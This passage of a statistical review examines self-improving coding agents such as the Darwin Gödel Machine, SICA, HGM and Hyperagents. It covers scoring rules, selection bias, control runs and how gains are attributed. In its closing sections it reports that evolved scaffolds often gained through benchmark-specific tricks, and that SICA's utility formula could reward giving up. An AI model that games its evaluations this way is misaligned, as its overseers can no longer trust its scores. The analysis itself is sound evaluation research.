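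The support is weaker for Polyglot. In that run, the variants used o3-mini to solve the benchmark tasks but Claude 3.5 Sonnet to modify themselves. The score measured how well a scaffold worked with one model, and the system used it to predict how well the scaffold would work with another. The Polyglot tasks are also less similar to self-modification. Only 10 of the 50 exercises are in Python, the language of the agent's own code, and adding a feature to an existing program is more like a SWE-bench task than like a short exercise.

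Having o1 choose the improvements makes the assumption easier to satisfy, because the parent then needs only the skill that the benchmark tests. But this fixed step also limits what the system can achieve, and *Hyperagents*, which has the same lead author, describes it as a bottleneck. *Hyperagents* also calls the link between benchmark skill and self-modification a "limiting assumption" that is unlikely to hold outside coding. On a poetry benchmark, for example, a variant could improve without getting better at editing its own code.

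In their review of earlier work, Zhang and colleagues state as fact the assumption that better performance on tasks directly reflects a greater ability to self-improve, and Sakana AI says that the results show it. The main evidence is the comparison with the control run without self-modification, which suggests that the later variants were, on the whole, better at making changes than the original agent.

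The lottery chooses parents from dozens of variants in the same archive, so its usefulness depends on whether a variant that scores 45% is a better parent than one that scores 35%. Later variants could be better than the original agent on average even if their scores were poor predictors of which would produce the best descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* examines this relationship and reports a mismatch between a variant's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement.

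## Scoring cost, descendants and the ability to improve

A variant's benchmark score doesn't show what the variant costs to run or how good its descendants will be. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) includes cost and time in the score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) pools a variant's results with those of its descendants, and Hyperagents measures how much a modification procedure improves the agents it works on. All three still use task scores during the search, but a system called ELITE does not.

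### Adding cost and time to the score

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, test each variant on SWE-bench Verified, on programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and on two sets of their own about editing files and finding definitions in a codebase. They then compute a utility:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

The score lies between 0 and 1, and any cost above $10 per task counts as $10. If the agent is still working after 300 seconds, SICA stops it and halves the utility.

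SICA keeps an archive, but it has no lottery. The variant with the highest utility so far always writes the next one, and the utility serves no other purpose. Two variants from the published run show how the weights can matter:

| | Iteration 12 | Iteration 14 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified tasks solved | 44% | 53% |
| Average score on the four benchmarks | 0.5925 | 0.62 |
| Average cost per task | $1.58 | $2.20 |
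| Average time per task | 103.9 s | 117.1 s |
| Utility from these averages | 0.670 | 0.657 |

For iteration 12, the three terms are 0.296 for the score, 0.211 for cost and 0.163 for time. For iteration 14, they are 0.310, 0.195 and 0.152. On these figures, iteration 12 would be chosen to write iteration 15, even though iteration 14 solved the most SWE-bench tasks in the run. The calculation is approximate because it uses averages instead of applying the time limit to each task, and a few timeouts could reverse such a small difference.

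Under these weights, one percentage point of accuracy is worth 20 cents or six seconds per task, so a variant that is five points less accurate still scores higher if it saves more than a dollar per task. That may be a sensible trade for someone who pays for the agent.

The formula can also reward giving up. An agent that returns nothing, instantly and for free, gets 0.5 on a task, while one that fails after spending $2 and 130 seconds gets 0.34. With that spending and time, attempting a task raises the expected score only if the chance of success is above about 32%, and the first SICA variant solved 17% of its SWE-bench tasks. The run doesn't seem to have favored agents that give up, since the SWE-bench score rose to 53% and the average cost stayed between $1.58 and $2.70 per task.

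Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA uses task performance as a proxy for a variant's ability to improve itself, which it doesn't test directly. Including cost and time in the score may make that proxy less reliable. A round of self-modification can take about an hour, whereas a benchmark task ends after five minutes, so a scaffold that scores well by finishing quickly may not be the best one for the longer job.

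Another way to adjust a variant's own score is to reward novelty. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the share of tasks a variant solves by the square root of its novelty, which is high if even the most similar variants solve different tasks. The two top-ranked variants form a group, share their logs and patches, and write one successor each, so the group never gets a score of its own. This system reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced as many variants. But it too uses task results to estimate a variant's promise in its ranking.

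### Scoring a variant by its descendants

HGM is named partly after the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. The clade metaproductivity (CMP) of a variant a is the score to expect from the best member of its clade at the end of the search:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], where a′ is a or any of its descendants at the end of the run

U(a′) is the share of tasks that a′ solves, and the expectation averages over the ways the rest of the run could go. This version of the formula assumes the search can identify which member is actually best. CMP depends on the search as well as the variant, because a variant that never gets to write a child can't have good descendants.

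Nobody can compute CMP during a run, since most of the descendants don't exist yet. HGM estimates it from the test results so far:

estimated CMP(a) = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

As a made-up example, suppose that P and Q have two children each and that every variant has attempted 20 tasks.

| Variant | Its own result | Its children's results | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
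| P | 10 of 20 (50%) | 8 and 7 of 20 | 25 of 60 (42%) |
| Q | 7 of 20 (35%) | 11 and 12 of 20 | 30 of 60 (50%) |

Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule, P would be 2.7 times as likely as Q to become the next parent. The clade results favour Q, because its children improved on it while P's children did worse than P. If their next children resemble the earlier ones, Q is the better choice despite its lower score.

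HGM uses Thompson sampling to choose which variant writes the next child. It draws a random number for each variant from a beta distribution, a curve over possible success rates that is centred near the variant's estimate and gets narrower as results accumulate, and picks the variant with the highest draw. This gives variants with few results a chance of being picked even when their estimates aren't the highest. If only P and Q were competing, Q would have the higher draw about 82% of the time early in the run. HGM also narrows the curves as the budget runs out, and with a tenth of it left, Q would have the higher draw more than 99% of the time.

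HGM tests variants in a separate step. In each test, one variant attempts one task. HGM chooses that variant with a second draw based only on the variants' own results, so a new variant that fails its first few tasks doesn't use up dozens more tests. After N tests, HGM adds a new variant only if there are no more than N^0.6 already, which allows about 55 variants for 800 tests. At the end, it picks the final variant based on the variants' own results.

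CMP is defined by the best member of the clade, but HGM estimates it by averaging all the clade's test results. HGM tests strong variants more often, which moves the average towards the best member's score. A clade with one excellent variant and many poor ones can still look worse than it is. For a variant without children, the estimate is its own score, so HGM starts from the same information as the earlier systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) mentions a later system, by Lai and colleagues, that also pools descendants' results and uses Thompson sampling.

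### How well scores predict descendants

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* tests whether a variant's score predicts how well its descendants will score. For each variant with descendants in the search trees of finished runs, it takes the score of the best descendant. It then computes the linear correlation between these scores and the measure each system uses to choose parents.

| Measure | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
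|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Clade estimate (HGM) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

In the weighted figures, a variant counts more when its prediction is based on more test results. In SICA, every variant attempts all the tasks, so weighting makes no difference.

A clade estimate that included the best descendant's own results would predict that descendant too easily. The calculation therefore leaves out the whole branch containing the best descendant, as well as the variant's own results. The variant's other branches seem to predict its best descendant better than the variant's own score does.

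The table supports the claim that a variant's own score is a weak guide to its ability to improve, but I would not rely on the exact numbers. They have no confidence intervals, and some must be based on very few variants. With a budget of 800 tests and about 60 tasks, SICA can fully test only 13 variants. Its SWE-bench run hit repeated errors after 360 tests, which is enough to fully test six. If the correlations come from these runs, the 0.444 correlation could easily be due to chance. HGM's figures can include only variants with at least two branches, because with fewer there would be no data left to predict from.

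Each system also builds a different tree and gives more children to the variants that rank higher on its own measure. The best of ten descendants will usually score higher than the best of two, so this probably raises all the correlations. A cleaner test would give each variant in a random sample the same number of children.

HGM also had the highest final scores, by small margins. All three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and each could run up to 800 tests. HGM's final variant solved 56.7%, two tasks more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 53.3%, and SICA's interrupted run reached 50.0%. On Polyglot, the figures were 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%, respectively. HGM used far less computer time than the Darwin Gödel Machine (517 versus 1,231 CPU-hours on SWE-bench), partly because it runs modifications and tests in parallel. HGM changes both how it chooses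 parents and how it allocates tests, so these results can't isolate the clade estimate's contribution.

### What the theorem assumes

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* also proves that exact knowledge of CMP would be enough to build a Gödel machine, which needs a proof before each rewrite. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Only the final agent's performance counts, and the machine earns nothing along the way.
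- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's chance of solving a task doesn't depend on when it tries or on what happened before.
- Searching for proofs uses up none of the budget, and the machine has full knowledge of its utility function.
- Every self-modification costs exactly one unit of a known, finite budget.

At each step, the machine in the proof chooses between keeping the current parent and keeping its newest child. All later variants descend from the one it keeps, so the value of keeping a variant is the expected performance of the final agent in that variant's clade. The proof mostly consists of showing that this value equals a version of CMP adapted to a setting in which the machine can't go back to older variants.

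The result gives a reason to aim for CMP instead of a variant's own score. It doesn't show how close HGM gets, because HGM only estimates CMP from noisy tests. The result also assumes that finding a proof takes no time, which removes much of the difficulty of the original problem, where the machine has to account for that time.

A variant can have a high CMP without being good at self-improvement. Suppose one variant scores 50% and produces only working copies of itself, while another scores 20% and has a descendant that scores 50%. If no agent in either clade scores higher, both variants have a CMP of 50%, although only the second led to any improvement. CMP doesn't subtract the starting score, because its purpose is to find the best final agent. It is also unclear how much credit a variant should get for later generations, since it wrote only its children, and they wrote the grandchildren.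 CMP uses more relevant evidence than a variant's own score, but it still measures the ability to improve indirectly, through task results.

### Making the modification procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 chooses the changes. The system in *Hyperagents* can also rewrite the procedure for choosing them. Each variant is a single program containing a task agent, which attempts the tasks, and a meta agent, which modifies the program, including its own code. The first meta agent gets little more than the location of earlier results, the number of rounds left and an instruction to modify any part of the code.

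The main experiments keep the model, the tasks, the evaluator and the rules for randomly selecting parents fixed, although some other systems also allow the evaluator to change. The S-shaped curve used to select parents has its midpoint at the average of the three best scores instead of a fixed 50%, so selection can keep favouring better variants as scores rise.

The meta agents added some tools without being asked. One was a performance tracker that compares the average of the last five scores with the average of the five before. Another was a memory file. According to one entry, generation 55 reviewed papers most accurately but too harshly, generation 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine the two.

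On Polyglot, the median score over five runs rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the tasks used in the search, close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's 38.0%. An editable procedure therefore brought no visible advantage in coding, where the fixed procedure was designed to work. It did help in two other domains, on held-out tasks:

- In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. The median accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 0% when the original meta agent made all the modifications.
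- In robotics, the agent writes a reward function, which tells a simulated robot what to aim for in training. The median score was 0.372, compared with 0.213 with the original meta agent.

The paper-review comparison is less dramatic than it looks. The first task agent scored 0% because its answers were not in the required format. There are only two possible answers, so an agent that always gave the more common one in the right format would score at least 50%.

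### Moving an improvement procedure to a new domain

*Hyperagents* introduces a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k, to score a meta agent by what it can do for a task agent. A meta agent M starts from a task agent A and produces up to k new ones, each by modifying A or one of its descendants. Validation tasks determine which of these is the best, and separate test tasks measure the gain:

imp@k = test score of the best new task agent − test score of A

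M stays the same throughout, so it can't improve itself during the test.

The main experiment used agents from five earlier runs on paper review and robotics for a new task, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The agent gives each solution one of four grades, and its score is the share that match human experts' grades. Each meta agent had 50 rounds.

To choose one agent from each earlier run, the researchers used a growth score, which is the average gain of an agent's descendants over the agent. Each gain is multiplied by 0.6 for every generation between the two. Unlike CMP, the growth score subtracts the agent's own score. In the family tree above, Q would get +13.5 points and P would get −7.5, ignoring a rule that candidates need at least three descendants. The growth score can also be misleading, because if an agent scores low by chance, its descendants will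 seem better than it even if they are not.

With the original task agent and meta agent, the median imp@50 was 0. With both parts from the earlier runs, it was 0.630. But this comparison can't separate a better meta agent from a task agent that is easier to improve, and Chen and colleagues did not count it as a swap test for that reason. A revision of *Hyperagents* from November 2026 adds runs that transfer only one part:

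| Part from the earlier runs | Median imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.000 | 0.000–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.000–0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

The comparison between "neither" and "meta agent only" is the most informative because the two conditions differ only in the meta agent. Both start from the same task agent and run for 50 rounds. The five runs with a transferred meta agent gained between 0.55 and 0.66, while none of the five with the original gained more than 0.13. This is direct evidence that the evolved meta agents were better at improving a task agent, in a domain that played no part in their development. Agents from a fixed-procedure version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to paper review and robotics had a median imp@50 of 0 after the same kind of transfer.

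The task agent again started at zero because of its output format, which makes the size of the gain harder to interpret. Since there are only four grades, always giving the most common one would score at least 25%. A large part of the 0.62 may therefore come from noticing and fixing the format, which the original meta agent mostly failed to do in 50 rounds. That is a real skill, but a narrower one than readers might infer from the number. A test starting with a task agent that already gives valid grades would be more informative. The closest run to this started with a human-designed grader and a transferred meta agent, and could keep modifying both. Its test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700 over 200 rounds, but there was no matching run with the original meta agent.

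Agents run for the same number of rounds may also use different amounts of computing resources. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) calls imp@k a concrete precedent for separating task scores from the ability to produce better successors, but recommends reporting gains relative to the test runs, tokens and computing time used. An evolved meta agent that reads long records before each change may use much more of these resources per round than the original.

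imp@k also measures only the ability to improve task agents, not the ability to produce better meta agents, which the recursive utility u^λ would count too. *Hyperagents* comes closer to testing this in longer runs, where the meta agent could keep changing. After 200 rounds of maths grading, runs that began with transferred agents reached a median of 0.640, and runs that began with the original agents reached 0.610. The difference was not statistically significant. The transferred agents may give a run a faster start without leading to a much better result.

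Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, compared improvers in a similar way and found none clearly best. In their system, AIDE², a human-built agent rewrites a simpler one, which does AI research tasks such as training models. The system keeps a rewrite only if the new agent scores higher on hidden data. Over 99 rewrites, the best score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the human-built agent's 0.749.

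The researchers then had one of the resulting agents rewrite other agents, as the human-built agent had done. According to Chen and colleagues, each agent did this three times from the same starting point, and the two sets of runs ended at 0.780 and 0.782. Srikanth and colleagues say that noise and the cost of further runs prevented a firm conclusion. The human-built agent was a demanding comparison because it had taken two years of work, so the new agent may still have been better at improving others than the simple agent it came from.

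## Estimating how large a gain is and what caused it

A variant that solves 30 of 60 tasks scores 50%, but it would probably get a different score on another 60 tasks of the same kind. The standard error gives the typical size of this variation. For a score p on n tasks, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 50% has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points on 60 tasks and 3.5 on 200. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so a score of 50% on 60 tasks is consistent with a true rate from about 37% to 63%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

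The formula treats the tasks as a random draw from a larger population, so it overstates how much a score would change if the same agent attempted the same tasks again. Suppose an agent always solves 24 of the 60 tasks, never solves another 24, and solves each of the remaining 12 half the time. Its average score is 50%, but only 12 results can change between runs, so the standard error of a rerun is 2.9 percentage points.

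Comparing two agents on the same tasks is also more precise than their separate standard errors suggest, because a hard task is usually hard for both. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (Nguyen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to an agent's prompt on 134 simulated household tasks. With one change, the agent solved 22 tasks it had failed before and failed 6 it had solved, a net gain of 11.9 percentage points. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives this gain a standard error of 5.5 points. A paired calculation, which depends on the 28 tasks where the outcomes differ, gives 3.8 points.

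### Why the best of many scores is too high

The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run produced 41 working variants. If all 41 had a true success rate of 50% and each attempted its own random set of 60 tasks, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. The highest of 41 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.17 standard deviations above the mean, so the top scorer would get about 64%, which is 14 points above its true rate.

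The bias is smaller when all the variants are tested on the same tasks, as they are in practice. An easy set of tasks raises every score, so equally good variants differ only by the noise between runs. With the mix of tasks in the earlier example, the highest score among 41 such variants would be about six points too high.

Real variants also differ in quality, so the one with the highest score is usually better than average as well as lucky. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) separates the two. On a fresh set of selection tasks, the score of the best-looking candidate overstates its true gain by

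(1 − h²) × σ × κ

on average. Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates, and κ is the expected highest draw (2.17 for 41 candidates). If real differences are as large as the noise, h² is 1/2 and σ is 6.5 × √2, or 9.1 points. The best-looking variant then appears to be 20 points above average but is really only 10 points above it.

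Keeping only apparent improvements adds to the bias when most changes do harm. Suppose a change lowers the true score by three points and the measurement has a standard error of three points. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement is on average 4.6 points too high, so the harmful change is kept with an average apparent gain of 1.6 points. AIDE² can make this error because it keeps a rewrite only if it scores higher.

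The bias also grows slowly with the number of candidates, with κ rising from 1.54 for 10 candidates to 2.51 for 100. This can distort comparisons between systems. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares pairs of equally good systems, one of which searched through more candidates. When each system's best score came from the same data as its search, the system that had searched more scored higher 71–88% of the time. Scoring on held-out items instead reduced the bias to at most 0.4 points.

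### The Polyglot gain on the full benchmark

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot variant scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark. Its gain over the first agent shrank from 24.0 points to 16.5.

Even the smaller figure is probably a little too high, because the full benchmark of 225 tasks includes the 50 selection tasks. The variant scored 30.7%, which is 69 tasks. If 19 of these were the selection tasks it had solved during the search, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%. On the same assumption, the first agent solved 25 of those 175, or 14.3%. The gain outside the selection set would then be about 14 points, with a standard error of roughly four. That is too large to put down to chance but well below 24 points.

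The score may have dropped from 38.0% to 28.6% because the variant was lucky on the 50 tasks, or because the search adapted the scaffold to them. A fresh run on the same 50 tasks would help to tell these apart, since only a gain from adaptation would persist. Zhang and colleagues don't report a separate score for such a rerun. Ordinary differences between the task sets may also contribute, because the drop is only a little larger than its standard error of about eight points.

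The SWE-bench result has no similar check, because all 200 tasks behind the final score also helped select the winner. Scoring ten points too high on the first 60 tasks by luck would add only three points to the average over all 200. The 50.0% is probably somewhat too high, but a bias of a few points would leave most of the 30-point gain.

### Repeating the whole run

Two runs of the same search can diverge, because a single early success or failure changes which variants become parents. To measure this variation, Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine three times on Polyglot. The mean final score was 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

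The paper doesn't state which tasks these scores come from, but they are probably from the 50-task subset. Scores on 50 tasks are always even percentages, and the only three even percentages that give this mean and sample standard deviation are 38%, 42% and 42%. The published run scored 38.0%, so it was probably the lowest of the three.

The repeat runs make it unlikely that the Polyglot gain depended on one unusually lucky search. They don't remove the selection bias, because each run reports its own best variant, so the scores can be consistent across runs and still too high. In the example with 41 equally good variants and separate task sets, the best score would average 64% over many runs, with a standard deviation of only about three points.

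Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread in final scores. If those scores follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation is about 1 to 14 points. Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs on SWE-bench, where each run costs far more, or for the control systems.

### What the control runs isolate

Each control changes one part of the Darwin Gödel Machine's search and leaves the rest alone.

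| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best variant is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, latest working variant is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the control, the original agent makes every change. The archive and the random selection of parents work as before, but better variants no longer do the modifying. The full system scores 11 points higher than the control on SWE-bench and 10 points higher on Polyglot, which is an estimate of what self-modification adds. The control still raised the SWE-bench score from 20% to 39% and the Polyglot score from 14% to 28%, so about three-fifths of the full system's gain on each benchmark did not require self-modification.

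A version that always chooses the best variant as the parent tests how much it helps to let weaker variants be parents too. This version still modifies itself but follows one line at a time, much as SICA does. Its performance drops about as much as it does with the fixed modifier.

The control without an archive did worst, gaining three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot, so self-modification without selection produced almost no improvement here. But besides being unable to return to old variants, this control accepts every new variant that can still edit code, however badly it scores, so one bad change weakens all later ones. The greedy control is a better comparison for judging the archive's value, because it can at least ignore a bad variant.

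The differences are less certain than they appear in the table. If both scores come from 200 tasks, the full system's 11-point advantage over the fixed modifier on SWE-bench is a little over two standard errors. On Polyglot, the 10-point advantage is five tasks out of 50, or about one standard error. The greedy control's 39.7% is not a whole number of tasks out of 60 or 200, so it is unclear which tasks it covers. Chance is a less likely explanation because the full system leads on both benchmarks, but repeat runs of the controls would be much stronger evidence.

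The number of working variants also supports the benefit of self-modification, and this evidence doesn't rely on small differences in benchmark scores. In the full system, 41 of the 80 new variants could still edit code, compared with 26 when the original agent made every change. Later variants seem to have edited their own code more reliably. However, having more working variants to choose from also slightly increases the upward bias in the full system's best score.

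### Unequal spending

A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run with the fixed modifier or without the archive cost about $10,000. Part of the difference arises because strong variants qualify for more tests and, as Zhang and colleagues note, the better agents cost more to run than the first one. Even so, the comparison holds the number of rounds roughly constant but lets spending differ.

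Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that keeps improving is preferable to one that stagnates, even if it costs more. The fixed modifier's progress did slow early, so another $12,000 probably would not have closed the gap. Spending the money on a second control run and keeping the better result probably would not have closed it either. If control runs vary as much as the three Polyglot runs did, the better of two would score only 1.3 points above the average.

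The second imbalance is in how much computation each agent can use per task. The best SWE-bench variant makes up to three attempts at a task, while the first agent makes one. No control gives the first agent three attempts and a way to choose between them. The table can therefore show that one search found a better scaffold than another, but not that the scaffold beats a simpler use of the same computation.

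The controls also don't show which of the six patches in the final variant raised the score, because they remove parts of the search, not parts of the scaffold. Nguyen and colleagues tried to find the source of a similar gain by dividing a prompt into four sections and letting an optimiser rewrite one at a time. Rewriting the section on when to retry, change course or stop produced the 11.9-point gain described above, while rewriting any of the other three made no significant difference. Rewriting all four with a shared budget gained only 1.5 points, because the optimiser had too few trials per section to accept any change. The size of a total gain therefore doesn't show which changes were useful.

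### A deliberately weak first agent

The size of a gain also depends on where the search starts. The Darwin Gödel Machine started from a deliberately simple agent and gained 30 points on SWE-bench. Its final agent scored one point (two tasks) below OpenHands, a human-designed agent that scored 51.0% with the same model. The 30-point gain therefore doesn't show that the search can improve a good design, which is harder because the easy fixes have already been made.

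On Polyglot, the best variant far outperformed Aider, an established coding agent whose developers had tested it on this benchmark for over a year.

Starting a search from an established scaffold, as one run of ELITE did, avoids the problem of a weak start. An alternative that takes less compute is to report the final variant's score next to the score of a strong human design run with the same model, tasks and limits, as Zhang and colleagues did for SWE-bench.

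### Does the search learn from its earlier designs?

Archives, parents and logs are useful only if a new scaffold benefits from earlier ones. The natural control for this is to generate the same number of scaffolds independently and keep the best.

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) makes this comparison with a fixed program that writes question-answering agents. In one version, the program receives every earlier design. In another, it receives only the seven designs it started with, so the new agents are independent of each other. In a third, it receives the seven best designs so far. Each version ran three times on four sets of questions, covering maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge and graduate-level science.

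| What the program sees | Best agent, training questions | Same agent, test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Every earlier design | 55.0 | 52.2 |
| Only the starting designs | 60.0 | 55.9 |
| The seven best designs so far | 60.3 | 55.2 |

The best starting design scored 49.0 on the test questions. All three versions improved on it, but building on earlier designs did no better than ignoring them. Results varied by several points between runs on some question sets, so the 0.7-point difference between the last two rows means little.

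El and colleagues also calculated when the savings from cheaper correct answers would cover the cost of the search. This happened after about 15,000 questions on two of the four sets and never on the other two.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found much the same with two more elaborate systems, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve. Each system designed scaffolds for GPT-4.1-nano to answer questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The baseline had a model write scaffolds independently of one another until 50 had run, while ShinkaEvolve tested about 60 and ADAS up to 90.

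When Gideoni and colleagues tested the chosen scaffolds ten times on each question, a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 probability of beating a run of the baseline's scaffold. Both performed worse than a scaffold that did not come from a search, which prompts the model with the same question several times and returns the most common answer.

Noise in the scores explains much of this. During the search, the systems tested each scaffold only three times on the 30 questions of a single year's competition. The scaffolds they chose lost more than ten points on the next year's questions, compared with about five for majority voting. The chosen scaffolds also scored lower when Gideoni and colleagues retested them on the original questions, so their first scores were partly luck. The newer questions may also be harder, which would explain a drop for both methods.

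Improving the testing helped more than making the search more sophisticated. After the baseline retested its most promising scaffolds with more repetitions, it chose one that did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that retesting only the top 20% costs half as much as testing every scaffold on the larger set. The Darwin Gödel Machine also tests in stages, reserving further tests for the most promising candidates.

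These two studies show that a rising best score is weak evidence of learning from earlier variants, since the best score also rises over independent attempts. They can't show that self-modification is useless, because they mostly use short questions with definite answers and the program that writes the scaffolds never changes. That makes them closer to the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed-modifier control than to the full system.

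### More attempts as an alternative to a better scaffold

The budget for a search could instead go toward more attempts at the tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared the two approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, starting from a scaffold whose only tool runs shell commands. Each method was limited to five rounds or attempts per task.

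Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts. Sequential refinement makes five attempts in a row, each with a summary of the previous one. Scaffold evolution rewrites one scaffold for all tasks, while per-task rewriting adapts the scaffold to each task separately. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Method | Without test results | With test results, solved at least once in five |
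|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the first scaffold | 68.2% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Scaffold evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Per-task rewriting | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without test results, the model itself had to choose among the parallel attempts, but sampling still raised the score by four points. Scaffold evolution ended with a score slightly below that of the first scaffold.

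Wang and colleagues also report single-attempt scores of 82.0% for parallel sampling and 69.7% for scaffold evolution. But parallel sampling reaches 82.0% by making five attempts and using the benchmark's tests to find one that passed, and an agent in ordinary use doesn't have those tests. The column above compares the two methods on equal terms, and the gap there is only three points.

An evolved scaffold can also be reused on new tasks without repeating the search, an advantage this comparison leaves out. Wang and colleagues tested this by evolving a scaffold on 45 tasks, choosing a version on 10 others, and measuring it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Individual models gained 1.2 points, stayed level or lost 1.4. A test on 34 tasks could miss a real gain of a few points, but it would probably have detected one as large as the Darwin Gödel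 Machine's.

The starting scaffold here was about as simple as the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent, yet the search found little to improve. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shell and a basic prompt are already enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks these models can solve. The models are also much newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A scaffold gain measured with one model may partly reflect how much help that model needed.

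The same researchers found large gains on long games, where an agent has to discover the rules and gets frequent feedback. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, they started with a strong human-designed scaffold and allowed 2,000 actions per game. Letting the agent rewrite its scaffold as it played raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The baseline had the same budget but a fixed scaffold. This is good evidence that rewriting a scaffold can help more than making further attempts with a fixed one. However, the agent adapted to one game at a time, so the experiment doesn't show that a rewritten scaffold improves later work in general.

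### Dividing a gain into its sources

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, use two extra measurements to estimate how much of a gain comes from additional computation and how much from tricks that fit only the benchmark. They start with the first scaffold and the evolved one, then make a modified copy of each:

- The copy of the first scaffold gets as much computation per task as the evolved one uses, for example by making several attempts and combining the answers. Its improvement over the original is the part that more computation can explain.
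- The copy of the evolved scaffold has the benchmark-specific tricks switched off. An AI agent looks for them, and a person checks its proposals. The resulting fall in the score is the part due to overfitting.

Whatever remains is an upper limit on the general improvement, because the agent may have missed some tricks.

Suppose an agent's score rises from 20% to 50%. The original scaffold scores 29% when given as much computation as the evolved one, and the evolved one scores 44% when its benchmark-specific tricks are removed. Of the 30-point gain, 9 points come from computation, 6 from overfitting, and at most 15 from a better design.

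Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of three search systems, 11 models and four benchmarks. In the 21 combinations with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%. The most extreme evolved scaffolds, which were for simulated household tasks, followed fixed rules and never called the model.

Results look much better on SWE-bench, where five of the seven combinations had significant gains and an average of about 90% of the gain remained after subtracting the effects of extra computation and overfitting. For the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, those two effects each explained 23% of a 27.1-point gain in one system. The benchmarks may differ because a fixed answer or a simple rule is less likely to work for fixing a bug in a large repository.

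But a large remainder doesn't establish a general improvement. In two of the five SWE-bench combinations, the method attributed the whole gain to the remainder, but the evolved scaffold did worse than the first one on held-out tasks. Selection bias could produce this pattern, because the gains were only 8.3 and 12.5 points and the search had picked the best of several scaffolds on the same tasks used to measure them. Ding and colleagues test each gain for statistical significance, but their test doesn't account for this selection, so a gain due to luck can pass the test and be counted in the remainder.

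Searches also tend to arrive at repeated sampling, a known technique. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), AI agents had to develop other agents, and the most successful designs for reasoning tasks relied on parallel attempts and majority votes rather than elaborate planning. The Darwin Gödel Machine's final SWE-bench variant similarly generates three candidate patches. Finding that extra attempts help is a real result, but a developer could add them by hand for much less than $22,000.

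Later attempts in the Darwin Gödel Machine's variant also use information from the earlier ones. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) tested whether such information helps, using 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. Two Claude models had four rounds per task. In each new round, the agent received either no information about its last attempt, its previous patch, or that patch with a list of the tests that still failed. Over 1,650 runs, the type of feedback made no detectable difference, and the gain from each further round shrank towards zero. However, the tasks left in later rounds were fewer and harder, which would slow progress with any method. The result suggests comparing the Darwin Gödel Machine's variant with a control that makes three independent attempts and uses the same final selection step.

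### The order of checks

The checks build on each other, so their order matters.

1. **Fresh tasks for the final score.** The first and final variants attempt held-out tasks under the same limits. Until this is done, any explanation may concern a gain that is partly luck. At $350 per 60 tasks, running both agents on the 300 unused tasks of SWE-bench Verified would have cost about $3,500, or a sixth of the original run. The final variant's extra attempts would push this up somewhat.
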